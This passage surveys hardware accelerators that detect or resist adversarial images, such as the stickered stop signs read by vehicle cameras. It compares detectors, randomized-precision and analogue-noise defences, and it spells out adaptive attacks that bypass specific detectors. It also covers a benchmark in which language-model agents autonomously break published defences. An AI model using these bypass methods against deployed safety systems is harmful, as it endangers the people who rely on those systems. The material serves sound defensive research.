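The result is a bitmask with a 1 for every important neuron and a 0 for every other. Gan and colleagues call it the image's activation path. Before deployment, they compute the paths of correctly classified training images and combine those of each class by bitwise OR, so the class path has a 1 wherever at least one image's path has a 1. The class path hardly changes after about 100 images.

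When the device classifies a new image, Ptolemy compares the image's path with the class path of the predicted class. A bitwise AND keeps only the 1s that both paths share. In this eight-neuron example, the score is the fraction of the 1s in the image's path that remain after the AND.

| Image | Path | Shared with class path | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "80 km/h" training image A | 0001 0110 | | |
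| "80 km/h" training image B | 0011 0100 | | |
| Class path, A OR B | 0011 0110 | | |
| New "80 km/h" sign | 0010 0110 | 0010 0110 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Stickered stop sign read as "80 km/h" | 1100 0100 | 0000 0100 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

The new sign gets a full score although its path matches neither training image's path. The model gave the stickered sign the same label, but mostly through neurons that "80 km/h" signs don't normally use. A random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote, uses the similarity to decide whether an input is adversarial. This takes microseconds on a small controller.

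The method needs class paths that differ. Their average similarity was 36.2% for AlexNet on ten random ImageNet classes but 61.2% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes resemble each other more. Traffic signs share shapes and colours, so their paths may also overlap considerably.

Gan and colleagues tested several ways to extract a path. The most accurate sorts the contributions, as in the example. A method that needs less computation counts a contribution as important if it exceeds a fixed threshold. The fastest uses fixed thresholds and works forwards, so one part of the chip can select a layer's important neurons while another computes the next layer. The hybrid uses thresholds in the first half of the network and sorting in the rest. The table gives the total time as a multiple of plain inference on the same accelerator.

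| Version | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward, sorting | 12.3× | 195.4× |
| Hybrid | 1.7× | 47.3× |
| Backward, thresholds | 1.2× | 3.2× |
| Forward, thresholds | 1.021× | 2.1× |

The paper's headline overhead of 2% is the time the forward version adds to inference on AlexNet, an old network with eight layers. On ResNet18, the same version makes inference take about 2.1 times as long. ResNet18 has more layers and a larger share of important neurons, so the chip cannot finish selecting them while it computes the next layer. Overlapping the two tasks reduces the delay but not the energy used for selection, and energy use rose by 16% on AlexNet.

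Dedicated circuits alone therefore did not make Ptolemy fast. With sorting, it was still more than twelve times slower than plain inference, and most of the speedup came from changing the algorithm. The forward version is less accurate. On AlexNet, its AUC was 0.03 below that of an earlier path-based detector, which the sorting version slightly outperformed. Sorting the contributions in only the last three layers was a better compromise on AlexNet, taking 1.1 times the normal time and energy with almost no loss of accuracy.

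### HASI: repeating the inference with noise

HASI classifies each image twice, once normally and once with some of the model's weights randomly left out. It relies on the idea that a small disturbance changes the model's answer more for an adversarial image than for an ordinary one. HASI uses randomness to detect attacks, whereas other accelerators use it to make them fail.

The detector calculates a distance by adding up the absolute differences between the class probabilities from the normal and noisy passes. Suppose an ordinary sign gets 0.90, 0.10 and 0 in the normal pass and 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 in the noisy one. The distance is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20. If a sign with stickers on it goes from 0.95, 0.05 and 0 to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, the distance is 1.30. HASI accepts images with a small distance, flags those with a large one, and runs more noisy passes if the result is unclear.

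HASI adds noise by dropping weights, and it drops more when the model is more confident in its first answer. Attackers can make adversarial images that the model classifies with very high confidence, and a fixed amount of noise separates these poorly from ordinary images.

Samavatian and colleagues report that HASI detected an average of 86% of adversarial inputs for VGG16 and 88% for ResNet50, with false alarms on 6% of clean images. The 14 rates listed for each network have simple averages of 90% and 94%, so the reported averages must use a different weighting. Feature squeezing, an established software method, had average detection rates of 55% and 79%. It detected only 4% to 9% of high-confidence attacks on VGG16, while HASI detected 78% to 96%.

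The noisy pass takes less time if the hardware can skip the missing weights, whose positions change every time. On an FPGA accelerator modified for this purpose, HASI took 1.58 to 2 times as long as plain inference. The paper's summary gives 14 to 20 times for software on a graphics processor, although its results section gives 6 to 20. On an ordinary desktop processor, the ratio was only 2.25 to 3. The large contrast in the summary is therefore due more to how badly graphics processors handle irregular gaps in the weights than to software in general.

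### DetectX: reading electrical currents

Some accelerators compute with analogue currents. They store weights as the conductances of tiny devices in a grid and take inputs as voltages. Each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents in a column add up to a weighted sum of the inputs, without digital multiplication.

In *DetectX*, Moitra and Panda (2021) found that adversarial images produce slightly larger total currents in the first layer than clean images do. The total adds the columns' absolute values, so 1.6 and −0.7 give 2.3. Because the natural difference was too small for a reliable detector, they trained the network in two phases. The first pushed the total towards 0.1 for clean images and 0.6 for adversarial ones. The second froze the first layer and trained the others adversarially, so that the model would also resist some of the weaker attacks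 that the detector misses.

A table on the chip converts the total into a probability that the image is clean. The detector draws a random number and accepts the image if the number is lower than that probability. An attacker can therefore benefit from repeated attempts. If the draws are independent, an image that has a 10% chance of acceptance and appears in ten frames has a 65% chance of being accepted at least once.

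DetectX uses 10 to 25 times less energy than the detection networks Moitra and Panda compared it with. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.895 to 1. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, its AUC fell to 0.65 for the weakest PGD attack tested, and 59.4% of the attacked images were accepted and misclassified. The system accepted and correctly classified 80.1% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 42.2% on TinyImageNet, compared with 87% and 53.5% for a normally trained model. DetectX also flags random noise. Moitra and Panda count this as a success, but cameras produce noise in low light, so DetectX may flag ordinary images too.

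None of these papers reports measurements from a fabricated chip, and their hardware evidence differs in kind.

| Design | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|
| DeepFense | Two FPGA boards, with power estimated by design software |
| HASI | FPGA prototype |
| TERMon | FPGA prototype of the decision circuit; a processor computes its inputs in software |
| Ptolemy | Circuit layout for a 15-nanometre process, with speed and energy from a simulator |
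| Sterneck and colleagues | Energy estimates for a digital accelerator |
| DetectX | Simulated analogue grid; the main tests assume devices without variation |

The assumption behind the DetectX tests matters because Moitra and Panda also found that detection gets worse when conductances vary, as they do in real memory devices of this kind.

### Attacks that know about the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten detectors they examined. Many failed even against attackers who did not know a detector was present. Differences from natural images that researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial ones disappeared once an attacker tried to avoid them. Unusual activation paths, sensitivity to noise and large currents could disappear in the same way.

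Gan and colleagues tested Ptolemy against an attacker who knows the model and the detector. The path itself depends on rankings and thresholds, which give PGD no useful gradient, so they attacked the activations behind it. The attacker picks an ordinary image x_t from the target class and looks for the change δ that minimises

Σᵢ ‖zᵢ(x + δ) − zᵢ(x_t)‖²

where zᵢ stands for the activations of layer i. A perfect match would give both images the same path. The attacker tries five target images and keeps the best match.

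The attack had no limit on how much it could change an image. It always fooled the classifier, with a mean squared change of 0.007, which corresponds to about 8% of the brightness range per pixel if values run from 0 to 1. Detection became less accurate as the attacker matched more layers, but Gan and colleagues report that Ptolemy still recognised the attacks.

However, this attack is much harder to carry out than it needs to be. In the eight-neuron example, an image gets a full score if all its ones fall within the four ones of the class path, which allows 15 different paths. The attack tries to copy every activation of one particular photograph, including those that do not affect the score. A more efficient attacker would replace the threshold with a smooth curve in the backward pass, as in the earlier example of rounded pixels, and suppress only the neurons outside the class path. Gan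 and colleagues tried a limited exhaustive search for images with the right path, but it produced unrecognisable pictures, and they left better search methods to future work. The evidence that Ptolemy resists adaptive attacks therefore comes from a test by its own designers, which did not include this more direct attack.

HASI did worse in its own test, where the attacker looked for an image that the model misclassifies and whose class probabilities match those of an ordinary image from the target class. At the strongest setting, detection fell to 81% for VGG16 and 39% for ResNet50. Samavatian and colleagues argue that these images are visibly distorted and can be detected by other means. On ResNet50 the change had an ℓ2 length of 47, about 12% of the brightness range per value for a standard 224 × 224 colour image. But a driverless vehicle may have no other means of detecting visible changes,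 such as stickers on a stop sign. The attack also left out HASI's noisy passes. An attacker could simulate many of them and directly reduce the average distance HASI measures.

Moitra and Panda call DetectX immune to attacks that target the detector, because the detector contains no neural network. They tested white-box attacks that raise the classifier's loss but none that also lower the total current. Such an attack looks straightforward, since the first training phase already uses gradients to adjust the current. An attacker can use the same gradients to change the image instead of the weights.

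DeepFense was tested only on MNIST digits against an adaptive attack that had to fool the classifier and every defender at once. With 16 defenders at the stricter of two settings, it stopped 84% of attacks, and the successful ones needed larger changes to the image. Three software defences stopped at most 1% of comparable attacks. At the stricter setting, DeepFense also raised false alarms on 27.6% of clean digits. The looser setting reduced false alarms to 8.4% but stopped only 66% of attacks.

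### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be used to construct a similarly robust classifier for distance ε/2.

Suppose a model with a detector accepts and correctly classifies every ordinary image. For every altered image within ε of an ordinary one, it either gives the right label or raises an alarm. The new classifier works as follows:

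1. It receives an image that an attacker may have shifted by up to ε/2.
2. It searches all images within ε/2 of the one it received until it finds one that the detector accepts.
3. It returns the model's label for that image.

The search always succeeds because the original image is within ε/2 of the input. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and every accepted image within that distance has the right label. The new classifier is therefore correct without rejecting any input.

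The proof gives a way to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. It doesn't provide a practical classifier, because nobody could run this search over all possible images, and it doesn't rule out a good detector. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of the claims implied a classifier far more robust than the state of the art. In such cases, it is more likely that the tests missed stronger attacks.

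The DetectX results on CIFAR-10 illustrate the check. With a budget of 32/255, no PGD image got through with a wrong label, while the system accepted and correctly classified 80.1% of clean images. If this held for every possible attack within 32/255, a classifier with about 80% robust accuracy at a budget of 16/255 would exist. The CIFAR-10 models from federated adversarial training reached at most about 60% against white-box PGD at half that budget, 8/255.

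### AI agents that attack published defences

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, which partly explains why so many detectors have been tested only by their own designers. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work, breaking defences against adversarial examples without human help. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as homework-style exercises but only 13% of those taken from real research code. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises.

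These results date from March 2025, and AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. Cheap automated attacks would help designers test a detector before they build it into a chip. They would also help attackers once the chip is in use, and a company can't replace a circuit in thousands of vehicles as easily as it can update software. Programmable designs are safer in this respect. Ptolemy runs its detection method as a short program on the chip, and TERMon keeps its thresholds in registers that engineers can rewrite.

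### False alarms when attacks are rare

Detector tests often use equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, as Gan and colleagues did. On the road, nearly every image is clean. Suppose a camera records 100,000 frames, a little under an hour of video at 30 frames per second, and 10 of them are adversarial. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% gives

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alerts and 0.05 × 99,990 ≈ 5,000 false ones.

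Only about one alert in 530 is real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

The table applies the same calculation to published rates. The rates come from different datasets and attacks, so they don't rank the detectors.

| Detector and test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFense, 16 defenders, adaptive attack on MNIST | 84% | 27.6% | 8.4 | 27,600 |
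| HASI, ResNet50, standard attacks | 88% | 6% | 8.8 | 6,000 |
| TERMon, PGD on CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 1.03% | 1.6 | 1,030 |

A high AUC does not guarantee useful performance at low false-alarm rates, because it averages over all thresholds. Sateesan and Dushku give an example from a related task, in which a detector had to flag images of house numbers shown to a model trained on CIFAR-10. In one of their measurements, the detector had an AUC of 0.836 but caught only 2.8% of the house numbers at a 1% false-alarm rate.

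Gan and colleagues report one result with 100% detection and no false alarms, for the DenseNet network, but this doesn't rule out rare false alarms. If a detector raises none on 10,000 clean images, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.03% at the 95% confidence level, or 30 false alerts per 100,000 frames.

### TERMon: a monitor for faults as well as attacks

TERMon monitors a model for unusual behaviour, whatever the cause. For each inference it records eight numbers, including the average brightness of the input, the largest activation in a late layer and the model's confidence. Engineers use clean images to determine the normal range of each number for every class. TERMon flags the inference if any number falls outside its range for the predicted class. This check takes two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at the circuit's highest speed, not counting the time the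 software takes to compute the eight numbers.

Sateesan and Dushku tested TERMon against random bit flips in a model's stored weights, which an attacker or a hardware fault can cause. Ten of 18 corrupted models with 32-bit weights lost between 49.6 and 73.7 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged an average of 88.1% of their inferences. The other eight models worked normally, and TERMon flagged about 1% of their inferences, the same as for an intact model. This low rate is useful on a satellite or a remote sensor, where engineers don't want to reload a model because of a harmless fault.

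Sateesan and Dushku's monitor did poorly against adversarial images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it flagged 16.1% of successful PGD images and 1.3% of successful FGSM images. The FGSM rate was barely above the 1.03% rate for clean images. The attacker in these tests did not know about the monitor, and Sateesan and Dushku do not claim that it is robust to adversarial inputs. The performance-counter monitor in *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses* may also miss adversarial images, because the hardware runs its intended computation on them.

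To reduce false alarms, TERMon raises a full alarm only if it flags at least two of the last three inferences. If each clean image has an independent 1.03% chance of being flagged, the probability of a false alarm in any three consecutive inferences is about 0.03%. At 30 frames per second, this still produces a false alarm every few minutes. A stricter rule, four flags out of six, would produce one false alarm in 9.2 million inferences. That would be one about every three and a half days of continuous video from one camera, or every 26 minutes across a fleet of 200 vehicles driving at the same time.

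Real video would probably produce more false alarms than this, because consecutive frames are not independent. A dirty sign that triggers a flag in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. For the same reason, if the detector misses a stickered sign in the first frame, checking more frames may not help much.

### What a device can do after an alert

The simplest response to a detected adversarial input is to discard the classifier's answer. This is reasonable for a face-recognition lock, which can stay closed and ask for a code, but dangerous for a vehicle approaching a stop sign. If the vehicle ignores the frame, it misses the sign, which may be all the attacker wanted. An attacker could even design a sticker that triggers the detector every time, without trying to fool the classifier.

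A device can instead use the alert to start a slower check, as HASI does when it adds noisy passes for unclear cases. If a fast detector flags 5% of frames and the slower check takes 50 times as long as an inference, the slower check adds an average of 2.5 inference times per frame. Each flagged frame must still wait for the slower check to finish, and attacks that the fast detector misses never reach it.

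The vehicle could also compare the answer with a map of known signs, slow down or hand control to a driver. TERMon supports such responses through a direct connection to a separate safety controller, which receives the alarm even if the main processor is busy. But with thousands of false alerts an hour, a vehicle that braked at each one would be unusable and possibly dangerous to the traffic behind it.

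The right response also depends on the cause. Reloading the model from a protected copy repairs corrupted weights but does not counter an adversarial sticker. TERMon does not identify the type of threat, so the safety controller would need other evidence, such as a checksum of the stored weights, to choose a response.

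## Accelerators that use randomness against attacks

An accelerator can also be designed to make adversarial inputs fail without detecting them first. Attackers usually tune an input to one exact computation, so it may lose its effect on a chip that computes slightly differently. Some designs vary the computation by switching randomly between versions of the model. Others rely on noise in analogue circuits or on arithmetic that introduces small errors.

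### How small errors can undo an attack

Suppose the camera's model computes one score for "stop" and another for "80 km/h", and picks the higher. A stop sign altered with stickers scores 2.00 for "stop" and 2.02 for "80 km/h", so the attack barely succeeds. If the chip's errors lower the second score by 0.05, the model classifies the sign correctly. The same error can make the model misclassify an unaltered "80 km/h" sign whose two scores are close, so these designs usually lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs.

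An attacker who can make larger changes to the input might raise the score for "80 km/h" to 3.00, and an error of 0.05 would then not change the classification. To stop such an attack, the randomness has to disrupt the attacker's search for those changes.

### Gradient masking and the test for it

In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. Rounding the pixels, as in the earlier example, makes the gradients zero, while randomness makes them noisy.

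Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the standard remedy for noisy gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). At each step, the attacker runs the random model N times on the same image and averages the gradients g₁ to g_N:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign( (g₁ + … + g_N) / N ) ]

Suppose raising a pixel's value increases the loss by 0.1 per unit on average, but randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single run gives the right sign for the gradient only 58% of the time. Averaging 100 runs reduces the noise to 0.05 and gives the right sign 98% of the time. PGD-20 then needs 2,000 pairs of forward and backward passes instead of 20, which is feasible for someone preparing one sticker.

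Athalye and colleagues used this averaging to reduce two published defences to 0% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. One defence randomly switched off some of the network's activations, and the other randomly resized and padded each image. Averaging doesn't defeat every random defence, because it searches for one change that works on most versions of the model. If the versions have different weaknesses, there may be no such change within the budget.

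### Random precision in the 2-in-1 Accelerator

*2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) creates the different versions by changing the number of bits the chip uses. With values between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.70 becomes 0.75 at 4 bits, 0.6875 at 5 bits and about 0.703 at 8 bits. Every weight and activation shifts a little, so one stored model gives a slightly different network at each precision.

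The idea came from a test on adversarially trained models. Fu and colleagues generated attacks at one precision, tried them at another, and found that they transferred poorly. They suggest that the difference in rounding between the two precisions outweighs the attacker's small changes to the input.

Their method, Random Precision Switch, uses randomness in both training and inference:

1. For each training batch, the computer picks a precision at random, generates adversarial examples with seven-step PGD at that precision and updates the weights.
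2. The model keeps separate batch normalisation statistics for each precision, which makes attacks transfer even less well.
3. On the device, the chip picks a precision at random, from 4 to 16 bits by default, each time it classifies an image.

The table compares this method with ordinary adversarial training at full precision, using PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. CW-Inf is another gradient-based attack, and Bandits is a black-box attack.

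| Test | Adversarial training | With random precision | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.02% | 82.16% | 0.1 |
| PGD-20 | 51.17% | 65.15% | 14.0 |
| CW-Inf | 57.88% | 71.44% | 13.6 |
| Bandits | 59.75% | 71.75% | 12.0 |
| Adaptive PGD-20 | 51.17% | 60.14% | 9.0 |
| AutoAttack | 47.18% | 54.56% | 7.4 |

In the first PGD-20 test, the attacker also picks a precision at random. If the set contains every whole number from 4 to 16, the attacker's choice matches the chip's one time in 13, so the 65.15% mostly measures how poorly attacks transfer between precisions. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows the whole set and uses the average output over all the precisions. This attack reduces the gain from 14 points to 9, and using 100 steps instead of 20 hardly changes the result (60.08%).

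AutoAttack lowered accuracy more than the adaptive attack did, even though AutoAttack's settings are fixed. One reason may be that it counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds. If a random model has an 80% chance of classifying an image correctly under each attack, it has only a 41% chance of doing so under all four. An attack that combined AutoAttack's variety with averaging over the precisions might push accuracy below 54.56%, so that figure is best read as an upper limit on accuracy under attack.

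Fu and colleagues argue that their method doesn't mask gradients, because it also resists Bandits, an attack that needs no access to gradients. However, Bandits estimates the gradient from differences between the model's outputs for similar images. If the chip changes precision between two queries, part of that difference comes from the change in precision. The results fit this explanation. When the maximum perturbation rose from 8/255 to 12/255, accuracy under Bandits fell by 13.7 points for the ordinary model but only 1.2 points with random precision. A black-box attacker could counter this by repeating each query and averaging the outputs.

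A randomized model with a robust accuracy of 60% might always classify the same 60% of attacked images correctly, or it might classify each attacked image correctly 60% of the time. Extra frames wouldn't help in the first case. In the second, a camera could improve its result by taking a majority vote over several frames. With 11 independent draws, an attack that works 40% of the time would succeed in a majority of them only about 25% of the time.

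The gains were similar on other datasets. Under PGD-20, robust accuracy rose from 27.97% to 41.74% on CIFAR-100 and from 51.53% to 61.84% on SVHN. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a different form of adversarial training, it rose from 32.77% to 42.88% under PGD-10. All these results come from the defence's designers, so an independent test with a stronger adaptive attack would be valuable.

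### Arithmetic units that change precision

Many chips can't switch precision freely without wasting time or space. One established design processes numbers one bit at a time, so it can handle any precision but needs eight cycles for an 8-bit multiplication. Another combines many 2-bit multipliers and finishes the same multiplication in one cycle. However, it supports only 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits, so it has to run a 5-bit calculation as an 8-bit one.

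The 2-in-1 Accelerator combines the two approaches. It groups small multipliers that each handle up to 4 bits, one bit at a time. For an 8-bit multiplication, it splits each number into a high and a low half. For example, 37 is 2 × 16 + 5 and 90 is 5 × 16 + 10, so

37 × 90 = 256 × (2 × 5) + 16 × (2 × 10 + 5 × 5) + (5 × 10) = 2,560 + 720 + 50 = 3,330.

Four small multipliers compute the four products in brackets at the same time, which takes four cycles. For 5-bit numbers, the chip splits each into 3 bits and 2 bits. For numbers of 4 bits or fewer, each small multiplier does a separate multiplication.

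Multiplying by 16 or 256 means shifting the bits to the left, and in older designs the circuits for shifting and adding take up 61% to 67% of the arithmetic unit. Fu and colleagues reduce this share to about 40% with a unit that computes several multiplications at once, adds all the products that need the same shift, and shifts only the total.

The speed and energy estimates come from a simulator based on a circuit design for a 28-nanometre process, and no chip was made. In simulation, the accelerator was 1.4 to 2.9 times as fast as Bit Fusion, an established chip design with adjustable precision, and 1.9 to 7.6 times as energy-efficient.

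These comparisons don't show that random precision saves energy compared with an ordinary edge chip. If the accelerator chooses each precision from 4 to 16 bits equally often, it uses 10 bits on average, while Fu and colleagues say that 8 bits or fewer are enough for most networks. The paper reports 36.5 times the throughput of DNNGuard for the same chip area when the accelerator uses 4 to 8 bits, but 17.9 times with the 4 to 16 bits used in the robustness tests. An operator can switch between these precision ranges while the device is running, giving up some robustness to use less energy when attacks seem unlikely.

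### Noise in an analogue chip

Analogue in-memory chips, like the one simulated for DetectX, compute inside the memory that stores the weights. This computation is inherently noisy, so the noise doesn't have to be added. In an IBM Research preprint, *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) tested whether this noise protects a real chip against adversarial attacks.

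The chip has 64 cores and can hold about 4.2 million weights. It stores them as conductances in phase-change memory, and a conductance never matches its target exactly. Writing a weight introduces an error that then stays roughly constant, apart from a slow drift. A second error changes each time the chip reads the weight, and the circuits that measure the output currents add more noise.

Lammie and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10, then retrained it with artificial noise so that it would tolerate the chip's errors. They compared five platforms:

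| Platform | Clean accuracy | Where the attacks were generated |
|---|---|---|
| Original model in exact arithmetic | 88.42% | Same platform |
| Model retrained with noise, exact arithmetic | 87.80% | Same platform |
| Simulated digital accelerator, 4-bit weights | 86.56% | Same platform |
| Software model of the analogue chip | 84.85% | Same platform |
| Analogue chip | 84.31% | Software model of the chip |

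The three attacks used were PGD, Square and OnePixel. Square changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, while OnePixel changes a single pixel. Neither uses gradients, so gradient masking alone cannot stop them.

The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. If the chip gets 843 of 1,000 images right and an attack makes it misclassify 281 of those, the rate is 33.3%. This measure leaves out images the chip already misclassified, so it doesn't reflect the accuracy lost to the noise. The chip's accuracy on unattacked images was 4.1 percentage points lower than the original model's.

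For all three attacks, the original model was the easiest to fool, followed by the retrained model, the digital accelerator and the analogue chip. Part of the improvement therefore came from retraining with noise, which doesn't require an analogue chip. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit from training with hardware imperfections, even when designers have limited knowledge of which ones will occur.

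The comparison also slightly favours the real chip, because the researchers generated the attacks used against it on a software model instead of on the chip. However, the software model was almost as robust when they attacked it directly.

### Which kinds of noise protect the chip

Lammie and colleagues then simulated one source of noise at a time. They adjusted the strength of each so that it reduced clean accuracy by the same amount, five percentage points in the main comparison. Noise added to a layer's output protected the model better than noise in its weights. Stronger noise gave more protection but reduced clean accuracy further.

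They conclude that the type and magnitude of the noise matter most and that its location matters very little. "Type" here means whether the size of the disturbance depends on the input. It does for weight noise, because the chip multiplies the weights by the input. But the weight noise and output noise in this test differ in both type and location, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

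Noise that changed during operation gave no more protection than errors set once, when the chip stored its weights, so unpredictability from one image to the next is probably not the main source of the protection. This weakens the defence against someone who owns a device, because an owner can measure errors that do not change.

The researchers simulated RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters that was too large for the chip. Analogue noise also made attacks on its text inputs less successful, but its accuracy on unaltered inputs fell from 86.20% for the original model to 81.96% on the simulated chip.

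### Attacks with the chip in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop attack, the attacker uses the real chip while searching for an adversarial input. The chip can't compute gradients, so Lammie and colleagues combined it with a software copy:

1. The attacker sends 2,000 known inputs through each block of memory and records the outputs.
2. The attacker calculates the weights Ĝ that best explain these measurements, by minimising the sum of ‖Ĝx − y‖ over all inputs x and measured outputs y.
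3. The attacker runs an image through the chip and records the input to every layer and the final output.
4. A software copy of the network uses these recordings and the estimated weights to calculate the gradient.
5. The attacker changes the image slightly and returns to step 3.

Suppose the chip stored a weight of 0.50 as 0.53. Single measurements might give 0.51, 0.56 or 0.52, but the average over many measurements approaches 0.53. Step 2 therefore removes most of the fluctuating noise and reveals the fixed error.

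PGD and OnePixel attacks built in this way fooled the chip more often than those built on the software model, but less often than attacks built and tested on the simulated digital accelerator. This is the best evidence that analogue noise gives some real protection. However, the PGD attack, as described, computes one gradient per step and doesn't average gradients over repeated runs. An attacker who averaged them might remove more of the chip's advantage.

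Lammie and colleagues emphasise that the attack requires extensive access. Their software could read the inputs and outputs of every layer, whereas an outsider would have to probe the circuits or use a side channel. They add that the images are specific to one chip and "not useful for large-scale attacks". This could help a manufacturer, since an attack on one vehicle's camera might fail on the rest of the fleet. But an attacker can try to design a sticker that works on most chips by averaging over many simulated chips with different errors. Attacks built on the general software model already worked on the real chip, though less well than those built on the chip itself.

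The protection may also be temporary. Lammie and colleagues expect it to shrink as engineers make analogue devices more accurate. Designers could add the most useful kinds of noise on purpose, but the chip would then be less accurate than it could be without them.

### Simulated crossbars and a better-informed attacker

In earlier simulations, an attacker's access to the hardware made a large difference. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated three versions of a crossbar, the grid of memory devices in an analogue chip. Their outputs deviated from the exact values by an average of 7%, 14% and 26% because of effects such as resistance in the wires. The simulator gives the same error whenever the input and weights are the same, so this defence depends on the attacker not knowing the errors rather than on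 randomness.

The least accurate crossbar raised robust accuracy by 35.34 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 22.69 on CIFAR-100 and 9.90 on ImageNet against an attacker who knew the weights but assumed exact arithmetic. These gains are for PGD with a budget of only 1/255. At budgets above 2/255, the exact model's accuracy fell to zero and the crossbars could not restore it. The least accurate crossbar also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 71.42% to 55.48%.

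The gains against Square were larger, averaging almost 50 points on CIFAR-10 for the middle crossbar. But the attacker had queried an exact digital copy of the model, whereas a real black-box attacker would normally query the device itself. Roy and colleagues also tested random activation and random padding, two defences that Athalye and colleagues had broken. Both did well against Square, so good results against an attacker who ignores the defence are weak evidence that it works.

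Roy and colleagues report that hardware-in-the-loop attacks "circumvent this robustness". In these attacks, the attacker runs the forward pass on a crossbar and calculates the gradient as if the arithmetic were exact. Success depends on how closely the attacker's crossbar resembles the target. Tao, Roy and colleagues report in a 2021 follow-up, *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, that complete access "significantly diminishes" the earlier gain.

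The IBM chip kept more of its advantage in a similar test. One possible reason is that an attacker with the right simulated crossbar sees exactly the errors the target will make, while a real chip adds fresh noise to every calculation. Another is that the attack on the IBM chip didn't average over that noise. Repeating the attack with averaged gradients could distinguish between the two.

### Adversarial training on analogue hardware

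If analogue errors give only limited protection, engineers might combine them with adversarial training. Tao and colleagues simulated this combination and found that adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to the crossbar's errors than normally trained ones, especially in their last layers. On the smaller crossbar, the adversarially trained networks lost an average of 6.2 points of clean accuracy, compared with 3.4 for normally trained networks. On the larger crossbar, the losses were 10.3 and 6.4 points.

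The next table gives results for a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10. The attacker used 50-step PGD and knew the weights but did not know about the crossbar.

| Training budget | Test | Exact digital | Smaller crossbar | Larger crossbar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 89.85% | 88.26% | 86.51% |
| None | PGD, 2/255 | 1.02% | 3.81% | 6.53% |
| 2/255 | Clean | 84.55% | 80.45% | 75.98% |
| 2/255 | PGD, 2/255 | 69.42% | 69.04% | 66.26% |
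| 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 | 16.20% | 24.12% | 27.79% |
| 6/255 | Clean | 75.22% | 70.91% | 69.27% |
| 6/255 | PGD, 2/255 | 67.25% | 64.84% | 62.88% |
| 6/255 | PGD, 8/255 | 37.69% | 41.31% | 42.20% |

For the adversarially trained networks, the crossbar helps only when the attacker's budget is larger than the one used in training. Otherwise, the model already handles the altered images, and the hardware's errors only reduce accuracy. Even with a larger attack budget, the crossbar doesn't always help. On CIFAR-100, a network trained at 6/255 and attacked at 8/255 had 20.12% accuracy on exact hardware and 18.21% on the larger crossbar.

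For a similar loss of clean accuracy, stronger adversarial training gives more robustness than analogue errors do. A network trained at 2/255 on the larger crossbar has a clean accuracy of 75.98%, close to the 75.22% of one trained at 6/255 on exact hardware. At an attack budget of 8/255, the crossbar network's accuracy is 27.79%, even though the attacker knows nothing about the crossbar, while the other network's is 37.69%.

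Tao and colleagues also replaced the crossbar with random noise that had the same mean and spread as the crossbar's errors in each layer. The noise improved robustness only about half as much, so the particular pattern of the errors seems to matter. An attacker could therefore learn something by studying the hardware.

### Approximate arithmetic and low voltage

Errors in digital chips can also hinder attacks. An approximate multiplier omits some of the circuits in an exact one to save energy, so it might return 140 for 13 × 11 instead of 143. In *Defensive Approximation* (2021), Guesmi and colleagues proposed such multipliers as a defence and reported that attacks built on a model using exact multipliers transferred poorly to one using approximate multipliers.

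But an approximate multiplier usually makes the same error every time it multiplies the same two numbers, so an attacker who has the chip can copy its behaviour. For 8-bit numbers, a table of 256 × 256 = 65,536 products reproduces the multiplier exactly. Siddique and Hoque later tested a range of approximate multipliers in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?* (2022). They concluded that approximation is not a universal defence, because some attacks did far more damage to the approximate model than to the exact one. An engineer would have to test each combination of multiplier and network.

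Lowering a chip's supply voltage while keeping its clock at normal speed produces errors that vary over time. Signals travel through the circuits more slowly, so some arrive too late and the chip uses a wrong bit. *Stochastic-HMDs* (Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, 2021) applies this to detectors that recognise malware from the instructions a program runs. The errors slightly shift the boundary between "malware" and "harmless" from one moment to the next, which makes it harder for an attacker to build an accurate substitute model by querying the detector. The lower voltage also saves power.

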